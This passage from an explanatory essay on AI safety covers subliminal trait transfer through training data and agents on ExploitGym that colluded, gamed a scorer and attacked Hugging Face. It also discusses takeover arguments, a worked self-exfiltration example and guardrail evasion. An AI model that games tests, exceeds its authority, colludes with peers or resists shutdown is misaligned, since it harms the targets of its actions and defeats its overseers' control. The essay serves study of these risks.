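The student only has to learn to answer 0.1. The smallest change that achieves this is to raise *a* to 0.05 and lower *b* to −0.05. Its enthusiasm for cats is now 2 × 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.05, a slight increase even though its *b* moved in the opposite direction from the teacher's.

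Now suppose an unrelated student gives the same number answer, *a* − *b*, but its enthusiasm for cats is *a* + 2*b*. It makes the same change to its connections, and its enthusiasm falls to 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05. Training on the same number raised the first student's enthusiasm for cats and lowered the second's. In a real network, the starting values affect what each connection does, so a student with different starting values may learn something quite different from the same data.

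This is why nobody could foresee the effect by reading the sequences. The data alone does not determine what the student will learn. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), instructions for similar traits, such as one about lions and one about tigers, may produce quite different numbers. Instructions with unrelated meanings may also produce numbers with similar statistics.

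Someone who can examine the model as well as the data has a better chance of detecting a teacher model's bias. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers calculated how a model's internal numbers would have to shift to fit sequences from a teacher with a bias towards cats, and compared this with the shift needed to fit ordinary sequences. The difference between the two shifts was weakly aligned with an internal pattern associated with the teacher's bias.

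### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem covers only the first small training step, but real training takes many. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the theorem guarantees nothing once the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point. Changing the teacher more gives the student a clearer signal up to a point, beyond which the student recovers less of it.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied the experiment with digits over many training steps. The pull towards the teacher's ability was weak but stayed positive throughout training, and it contributed to what the student learned. They tested a proposed remedy, which weakened the pull but did not stop the student from acquiring the ability.

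A shared base model isn't always enough to pass on a trait, either. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that in three open models, the student did not pick up the trait when training could adjust all the connections freely, but did under a more restricted form of training that developers often use because it is cheaper. The procedure for adjusting the connections also mattered. A simple one fitted the numbers about as well as a more elaborate one but did not pass on the trait, so a developer can't tell from a good fit whether the student has picked up a trait.

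This is the clearest example of inhuman generalization among the three cases. A person who copied out a cat lover's numbers would not grow fonder of cats, and nobody would predict this effect by imagining themselves in the student's place. As with the network that adds using waves, the explanation is mathematical and has no counterpart in how people learn.

A fondness for cats is harmless, but the theorem applies to any trait. A developer who trains one model on the output of a closely related one therefore can't make the data safe just by removing everything objectionable from it. The developer also has to know whether the model that produced the data behaves well.

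### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a software weakness. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI research model.

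Nobody had directed the agents to carry out the attack. METR took it to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the required answers without solving the tasks. But after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. Fortune (2026) had reported in late July, a month before METR's report, that the agents seemed to be looking for answers to the test.

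OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had. The attack did not improve their scores. Even an observer who knew the agents were trying to pass the test could not have predicted the attack without knowing about this mistake.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) emphasizes the search for solutions more, but agrees that many agents continued the attack because of what they believed about the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the independent investigators, writes that learning about the scorer was the most common reason the agents gave in their reasoning. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access that the group could share.

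This evidence about motive has limits. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Agents may also not write down everything that influenced them.

### What the agents had learned in training

OpenAI traces the attack to several habits that carried over from training. It trains some agents to divide work and send one another messages, and believes this led other agents to communicate when they were not supposed to. During one training run that contributed to the main model, elaborate forms of cheating became more common, and the training then reinforced them.

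The agents also rarely gave up. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and some of these may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Persistence helps on hard tasks, but an agent that keeps working on an impossible one has nothing left to try except cheating.

This explanation comes only from OpenAI, because METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Earlier work by Wang and colleagues makes the explanation more plausible. They found that models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though not broadly malicious.

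Much of what happened on the board resembles human behaviour. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and found that over 90% quickly joined in. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they generally tended to help their "peers". According to OpenAI, one agent stopped because it had no authority to act against Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. A few agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical".

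### The boundary that held

Pachocki observes that the agents never manipulated people into helping them, but broke other boundaries that followed from the same values. In one exchange that OpenAI describes, an agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access. The agent itself raised the ethics of doing so, and another agent told it not to write without explicit consent. Yet agents on the same board were breaking into the company's servers.

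The boundary was not perfect. Greenblatt reports that agents only rarely seemed inclined to deceive humans, but one of the worst cases he found was an agent that proposed a malicious software change with a misleading description.

Someone who refused to send an improper email out of respect for other people's rights would presumably refuse to commit a break-in for the same reason. The agents may have learned a rule about manipulating people without learning the principle behind it. Pachocki says that rewarding good behaviour can work very well in the average case but depends heavily on which situations the training covers. A model may then behave well in those situations and badly in others that a person would find obviously similar.

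People's morals can be uneven too. A burglar may think it shameful to cheat an old woman out of her savings, and employees who would never steal from a colleague may help their firm break the law. The attack was therefore not clearly inhuman. It combined cheating, persistence and loyalty to a group in a way few people would have predicted, but all three are familiar in humans. The scale was less familiar, since hundreds of copies of the same model could share a weakness and respond to the same message within hours.

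The setting also affected how these habits carried over. OpenAI later found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. The July tests had run without those protections.

A good character may also be less dependable after this kind of training. Pachocki warns that a model whose thoughts seem well-intentioned can learn to adapt those thoughts to serve a goal if developers train it hard enough on very difficult tasks. Marks and colleagues, writing before the attack, had not found their account any worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when this later training grew substantially. But they expect that much more of it could give a model ways of pursuing goals that do not come from any human-like character.

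## Whether an AI with inhuman motives can be safe

If harder training gives models goals that do not come from any human-like character, people will need to know whether such models can be safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that such models can't be safe once they are powerful enough. The book is mainly about superintelligence, or AI much better than people at almost every kind of thinking.

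### The argument from alien drives

Carlsmith wrote a long reply to the book shortly before he joined Anthropic, though he was speaking only for himself. He understands its central argument roughly as follows:

1. Developers who use anything like current methods will produce AIs with a complicated tangle of strange drives, which happen to lead to the behaviour that training rewards.
2. In new situations these drives come apart from human values, so the world such an AI would like best is almost worthless to people.
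3. A superintelligent AI could take over the world and reshape it to suit its drives.
4. Therefore, if anyone builds a superintelligence with such methods, it will take over and destroy what people value.

The argument does not require an AI to have feelings. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the book's online supplement, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue had no passion for chess, but it behaved as though it wanted to win. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would more likely kill people out of indifference, as a side effect of pursuing something else, than out of hatred.

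They support the second premise with a comparison to evolution. Natural selection in effect trained people to pass on their genes, and for most of prehistory human drives served that purpose well. Then people invented birth control, and birth rates fell sharply. People had wanted sex and company all along, not copies of their genes. According to *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what’s the problem?*, a superintelligence would constantly be in unfamiliar situations because it would have options nobody had before, including ones it had invented itself.

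Yudkowsky and Soares add that the best solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme. Suppose an AI has £100,000 to run a factory and must produce as many goods as possible. Each pound spent on machines adds two items, while a pound spent on safety guards adds none. The AI will spend all £100,000 on machines, even though it has nothing against the workers. A less thorough manager might have left some money for guards, so the harm comes from both the incomplete goal and how effectively the AI pursues it.

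### Evidence from current models

Yudkowsky and Soares think that existing models behave as their theory predicts. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* lists many cases. One user reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks, apologised when caught, and then cheated again in places harder to spot. In a computer game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled players into a small box in a misguided attempt to protect them.

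Yudkowsky and Soares's most interesting case is ChatGPT's behaviour with people who are losing touch with reality. ChatGPT readily describes encouraging delusions as harmful, but it has encouraged them in long conversations. A model can therefore know what people would want and still not do it. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they can't say why. The model may have had a strange drive, such as one towards a certain kind of user satisfaction, or it may only have had trouble using its knowledge six hours into a conversation.

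Carlsmith partly doubts the first premise because of the order in which models learn. Natural selection could not have made people want to spread their genes as such, since people had no concept of genes until recently. A language model learns from human writing, so it has concepts such as honesty and harmlessness before developers start training it to behave well. He accepts that a model can understand a concept without being motivated by it, but he thinks that having these concepts early makes the model's motives more likely to be built from them.

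*LLM cognition is probably not human-like* raises a possible objection with a thought experiment. Suppose aliens trained the same kind of network on their own Internet. It might predict their writing with much the same mechanisms our models use to predict ours, without thinking like the aliens at all. Training on human text would then not guarantee that our models think like humans. Carlsmith can accept this, because by "human-like" motives he means motives built from human concepts, whatever method the model uses to apply them. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips, as people understand paperclips, would have human-like motives in this sense, although no person has ever had that aim.

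He also thinks that pessimists count only half of the evidence. Many people took it as a bad sign when Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist in 2023 that he was the only person it had ever loved. He thinks those people should also count it as evidence that so many later models don't say such things.

When models misbehaved, Carlsmith found that they mostly had aims people would recognise, such as finishing a task or avoiding being switched off. He had not seen a model reason that the world it most wanted would be worthless to people and that it should therefore scheme to take over. The attack on Hugging Face, which happened after he wrote this, fits the pattern because the agents were mainly trying to cheat on a test.

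Even so, Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that models' motives would look very strange if researchers really understood them. He found the reasoning transcripts from OpenAI and Apollo Research "fairly creepy". He therefore spends most of his reply on what would follow if the first premise were true.

### Refusing harmful actions

Carlsmith agrees that strange motives would be disastrous in what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign, an AI that people trust to pursue its goals without limit and without accepting correction. If its goals were even slightly wrong, nobody could stop it from optimising the world for them. Carlsmith accepts that current methods cannot produce a safe sovereign, but he doesn't think anyone should try to build one. Even a sovereign with perfect values would take control away from people, though it would use that control well.

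He wants developers to build AIs that follow instructions and do not "go rogue", which includes seizing power and resisting shutdown. Such an AI would be safe because it rejected certain actions, not because it wanted the right future. Similarly, a person who refuses to lie won't lie now even if this means she tells five lies later, because she is judging what she is about to say, not trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. In the same way, an AI that followed instructions would let its owners switch it off today, even though it could then follow no more instructions.

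Carlsmith uses four factors to describe the motives that determine whether an AI goes rogue. Satisfaction is how happy the AI is with the best option that does not involve going rogue. Inhibition is how averse it is to the steps it would have to take to go rogue. Failure aversion is how much it wants to avoid the consequences of a failed attempt, and ambition is how much it wants the power it would gain.

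Suppose a company tells an AI to make as much money as possible over ten years. The AI could secretly copy itself to outside computers, where nobody could change its instructions. Carlsmith gives no formula, but a simple one shows how the factors interact. If the attempt would succeed with probability *p*, the AI makes it when

*p* × ambition − (1 − *p*) × failure aversion − inhibition > satisfaction

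Suppose ambition is 100, failure aversion 50, inhibition 30 and satisfaction 60. If success is certain, the left side is 100 − 30 = 70, so the AI copies itself. If the company improves its security and the chance of success falls to 90%, the left side is 90 − 5 − 30 = 55, so the AI stays where it is. Training that raised inhibition to 50 would also stop the AI from copying itself, even if success were certain.

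Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many drives will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always have a use for more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that this shows only that the AI has some ambition, not that its ambition outweighs the other three factors.

This disagreement depends largely on how easily an AI could take over. If success were certain, failure aversion would not matter. If the AI also had so many ways to take over that it could choose one it had no aversion to, inhibition would not matter either. An ambition of only 61 would then be enough to make the AI in the example go rogue. Both conditions may hold for a superintelligence. Carlsmith is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, because developers can still restrict their options. He hopes these AIs could do much of the research needed to make later ones safe.

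The company in the example gave its AI a long-term goal on purpose, and Carlsmith takes this source of ambition more seriously than accidental drives. Businesses will want AIs that work towards results over several years. He points out that pursuing such results is different from wanting to control the whole future of the universe, and that an AI might pursue profit only because its instructions say so.

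An AI that is forbidden to lie or break the law will find it harder to make money, so a capable one may look for ways around its restrictions. For example, it might mislead customers using only true statements. AI safety researchers call this the problem of the nearest unblocked neighbour. Developers can't solve it by making every restriction absolute, because an AI that avoided any risk of breaking a rule would be of little use.

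### Whether the comparison with image classifiers holds

Carlsmith argues that an AI's restrictions can work even if its concepts differ somewhat from people's. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in every training case but differs from it in some others. The AI could still be honest in every situation it actually meets, just as two honest people can disagree about far-fetched cases and still trust each other.

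His main comparison is with image classifiers. Adversarial examples show that classifiers recognise cats in a somewhat inhuman way, yet they can usually recognise a cat in a new photograph. Similarly, an AI with strange motives will do something odd on some inputs, but it may not receive those inputs in practice, and the odd behaviour may not be an attempt to seize power.

He concedes that stranger motives make it harder to predict how an AI will act in a new case. He also says that an AI that might destroy the world has to be far more reliable than a classifier. A rough calculation shows how much more. Suppose an AI gets 1,000 opportunities a day to do something irreversible, and independently takes one in a million of them. The chance that it does so at least once in a year is

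1 − (1 − 0.000001)^365,000 ≈ 0.31

A classifier with the same error rate would mislabel one picture about every three years, and its owner would be delighted.

If people could stop all but one in 1,000 of the AI's attempts, the chance of an irreversible failure would fall to about 0.04% a year. The comparison with classifiers is much more reassuring for an AI that people can usually stop than for one whose first attempt would succeed. Carlsmith expects that if a few copies of an AI went rogue, the others could help deal with them. This would not work if the copies shared the same fault, which would also make the assumption of independent failures wrong.

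Reliability is also harder to test in an AI than in a classifier. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. They could run that many on a computer, but they can't safely give an AI a real chance to take over the world to see what it does. A scheming AI might also behave well because it suspected a test. Carlsmith, who is very worried about scheming, agrees that classifiers have no equivalent problem.

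Another difference is that an AI with a goal may search for the cases where its restrictions fail. Suppose it has 1,000 possible actions, 100 of them dishonest, and its concept of schmonesty rules out 99 of those 100. If it picked at random from the remaining 901 actions, it would choose the dishonest one about 0.1% of the time. If it picks the most profitable action, and that one is dishonest, it will choose it every time. A tiny gap in the concept then matters as much as a large one. Similarly, image classifiers are reliable on ordinary photographs but not when someone is looking for their mistakes. Here, the AI can find the gap in its own concept just by pursuing profit.

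Carlsmith answers that recognising a cat is easier than drawing the most cat-like picture possible, and that rejecting bad actions is more like recognising a cat. But the AI in the example can find the gap just by maximising profit, without trying to be as schmonest as possible. A fully human concept of honesty might have gaps too, though strange motives make the gaps harder for people to anticipate.

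Carlsmith is right that Yudkowsky and Soares have not shown that every small flaw in an AI's restrictions would lead to catastrophe. Still, he calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives. He wants early AIs to help find a way to avoid this.

### Pachocki on human values

Pachocki warns that nobody can assume an AI will follow human principles, or generalize from them as a person would, because machine intelligence arises from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence did. He distinguishes two aims for developers. Goal alignment means an AI tries to do what it has been asked. Value alignment means it holds general principles and acts reasonably on them, even when its instructions conflict or someone is trying to mislead it.

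Pachocki considers value alignment more important in the long run, and wants AIs to keep human values whether or not they believe anyone is supervising them. This is more than Carlsmith asks for. An AI that only rejected rogue actions might still do harm in a way nobody had thought to rule out, whereas one with good values might notice the harm on its own. But that AI would have to extend its values to new cases as people would, and Pachocki says developers can't assume it will.

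He therefore thinks the ability to check how models behave is, for now, arguably more important than the methods for training them to behave well. He doubts anyone will soon have a good theory of generalization without help from more powerful AI. He also believes no laboratory has solved these problems well enough to keep increasing its models' power at full speed for much longer. This warning carries some weight because it goes against his company's commercial interest, though he also argues that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI.

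### A dilemma about human-like AI

If strange motives are hard to predict, developers might try to make AI think more like people. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* cites the writer Tsvi, who argues that an AI of roughly human ability will cause trouble whether or not it thinks like a person.

If the AI's abilities come from the same sources as a person's, developers could probably make it much more capable quite easily. They could let it hold far more ideas at once than a brain can, or find one unusually productive way of thinking and copy it to ten thousand minds. People might then have very little time to make sure the AI was safe.

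If an AI's abilities come from somewhere else, people can't understand it by putting themselves in its place, as they do with one another. They can only look for patterns in its past behaviour, and those patterns may fail to hold when it starts using its abilities in new ways.

Neither half of the dilemma is conclusive. The first half is only about how fast an AI could improve, so a human-like AI with good motives might improve quickly and still be safe. On the second half, Tsvi allows that law, negotiation and mathematical proof might constrain very different minds in ways people can foresee. People can also understand methods they don't use themselves, as researchers did with the network that adds using waves, though that network was tiny. And because an AI can be partly like a human, a real one could present some of both difficulties.

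### Giving AI human social instincts

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wants to find out how people come to care about one another and use the answer in designing AI. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that he divides the brain into two systems. One learns from experience, much as a neural network does. The other is mostly fixed from birth and supplies the rewards that determine what the first learns to pursue.

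In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes describes dozens of these innate rewards and penalties, such as a reward for eating when hungry and a penalty for feeling pain. He thinks some of them come from a circuit for compassion and spite in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain. One of these, which he calls Approval Reward, makes people enjoy it when others think well of them. He believes it also leads them to follow norms and take pride in their principles, sometimes even when everyone around them disapproves.

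This would explain why people find it shocking when someone treats others as mechanisms to exploit, like a car engine. An AI without such rewards might treat people that way by default. If developers could build in the right rewards, they would be choosing the AI's basic drives instead of accepting whatever mix training happened to produce.

Byrnes writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that nobody yet knows what code would produce good social motives. In the discussion of his earlier essay, he said he had not meant to suggest that an AI with Approval Reward was "definitely a great plan".

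The main objection is that people are dangerous too. Many who took part in slavery and genocide had ordinary social instincts. Some persuaded themselves that their victims were not really human, and others feared for their families if they objected. A desire for approval can make this worse when the people they want it from are doing wrong. People also behave well partly because others are strong enough to punish them, and there might be no one strong enough to punish a superintelligence.

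Some normal human motives would also be unwelcome in an AI. As Carlsmith notes, people generally resist being killed or brainwashed, so an AI with the same motives would presumably resist being shut down or retrained. Developers could try to copy only the instincts they wanted, such as compassion, and leave out spite and the fear of death. But no person has ever had that combination, so experience with people would be less useful for predicting how such an AI would behave.

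### An AI that predicts but has no goals

Dietrich, Fields and colleagues argue in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* that developers should not try to replicate people. They favour many kinds of intelligence that complement human beings, though they consider empathy and caring important for working together. Another proposal is to build AI systems without goals.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would try to explain the world rather than act in it. One part would form theories to explain its observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities to show its uncertainty. In Carlsmith's terms, it would have no ambition, so its safety would not depend on strong enough inhibitions.

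Scientists could use the Scientist AI in their research, including research on AI safety. It could also act as a guardrail for AIs that do have goals. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm. If the limit were one in 1,000 and the estimate were one in 50, the system would block the action.

However, the guardrail would fail to recognize some dangers. An agent that kept changing its plan until the Scientist AI approved it would tend to find actions whose danger the Scientist AI had underestimated, much as the profit-seeking AI found the gap in its concept of honesty. Keeping the two systems separate would still help, because the Scientist AI would have no stake in the agent's plan. People could also take repeated rejections as a warning that something was wrong.

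It may be hard to train a powerful predictor that has no goals. Language models learn to imitate characters with goals just by predicting text. Developers would have to make sure the Scientist AI described such characters without acting like them.

### What AI does not inherit from animals

K. Eric Drexler, a researcher who has long argued for alternatives to human-like AI, thinks people expect AI to want power and survival partly because every intelligent creature they know is an animal. He explains in *The Resource Frame* that every living thing's ancestors all survived long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation underlies everything else animals do. AI developers select parameters, network designs and training methods by how well the results perform useful tasks, which doesn't require a system to protect itself.

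An AI might still acquire a drive to protect itself without having evolved one. Omohundro (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and their goals unless designers take steps to prevent it. The argument assumes only that a system has a goal and can recognize what would interfere with it. For example, an AI built to make money for its owner can't make any more once it is switched off, so its goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off.

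The two arguments are compatible. Drexler shows that intelligence can exist without an animal's drives, while Omohundro describes what might happen if developers give an intelligent system a goal. Carlsmith's four factors suggest that the tendency Omohundro describes could be too weak to determine what an AI does. An AI like the one Bengio and colleagues propose would not have this tendency at all, provided it really had no goals.

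Some philosophers go further than Drexler. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* argues that today's systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them, and would sit idle forever if nobody asked them anything. That describes chatbots reasonably well, but not the agents that attacked Hugging Face on their own initiative. Those agents had no ancestors that struggled to survive, but OpenAI's account suggests that training had rewarded persistence and cheating. Selecting systems for good results can therefore produce harmful drives.

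Natural selection could also begin to act on AI systems. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich discuss Dan Hendrycks's argument that this would give them instincts for self-preservation and dominance. Competition between companies favours some systems over others, but customers normally choose useful ones. Selection would favour self-preservation only if resisting replacement helped systems last longer or spread more widely.

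Drexler's alternative is to divide the work among many specialised systems. *Book Review* (2019), an essay on his *Reframing Superintelligence*, compares this to building separate machines for different physical tasks. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, but people built the car, the crane and the gun. They could likewise build one AI to design rockets and another to plan election campaigns. Neither would be able to do the other's job or have any broader aims.

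*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* notes that there may still be pressure to build agents. A customer using separate services to start a business would have to choose which to use, check their results and pass the work from one to the next. A single agent could do all of this for her, but to do it well, it would need a long-term goal and the freedom to choose its own steps.
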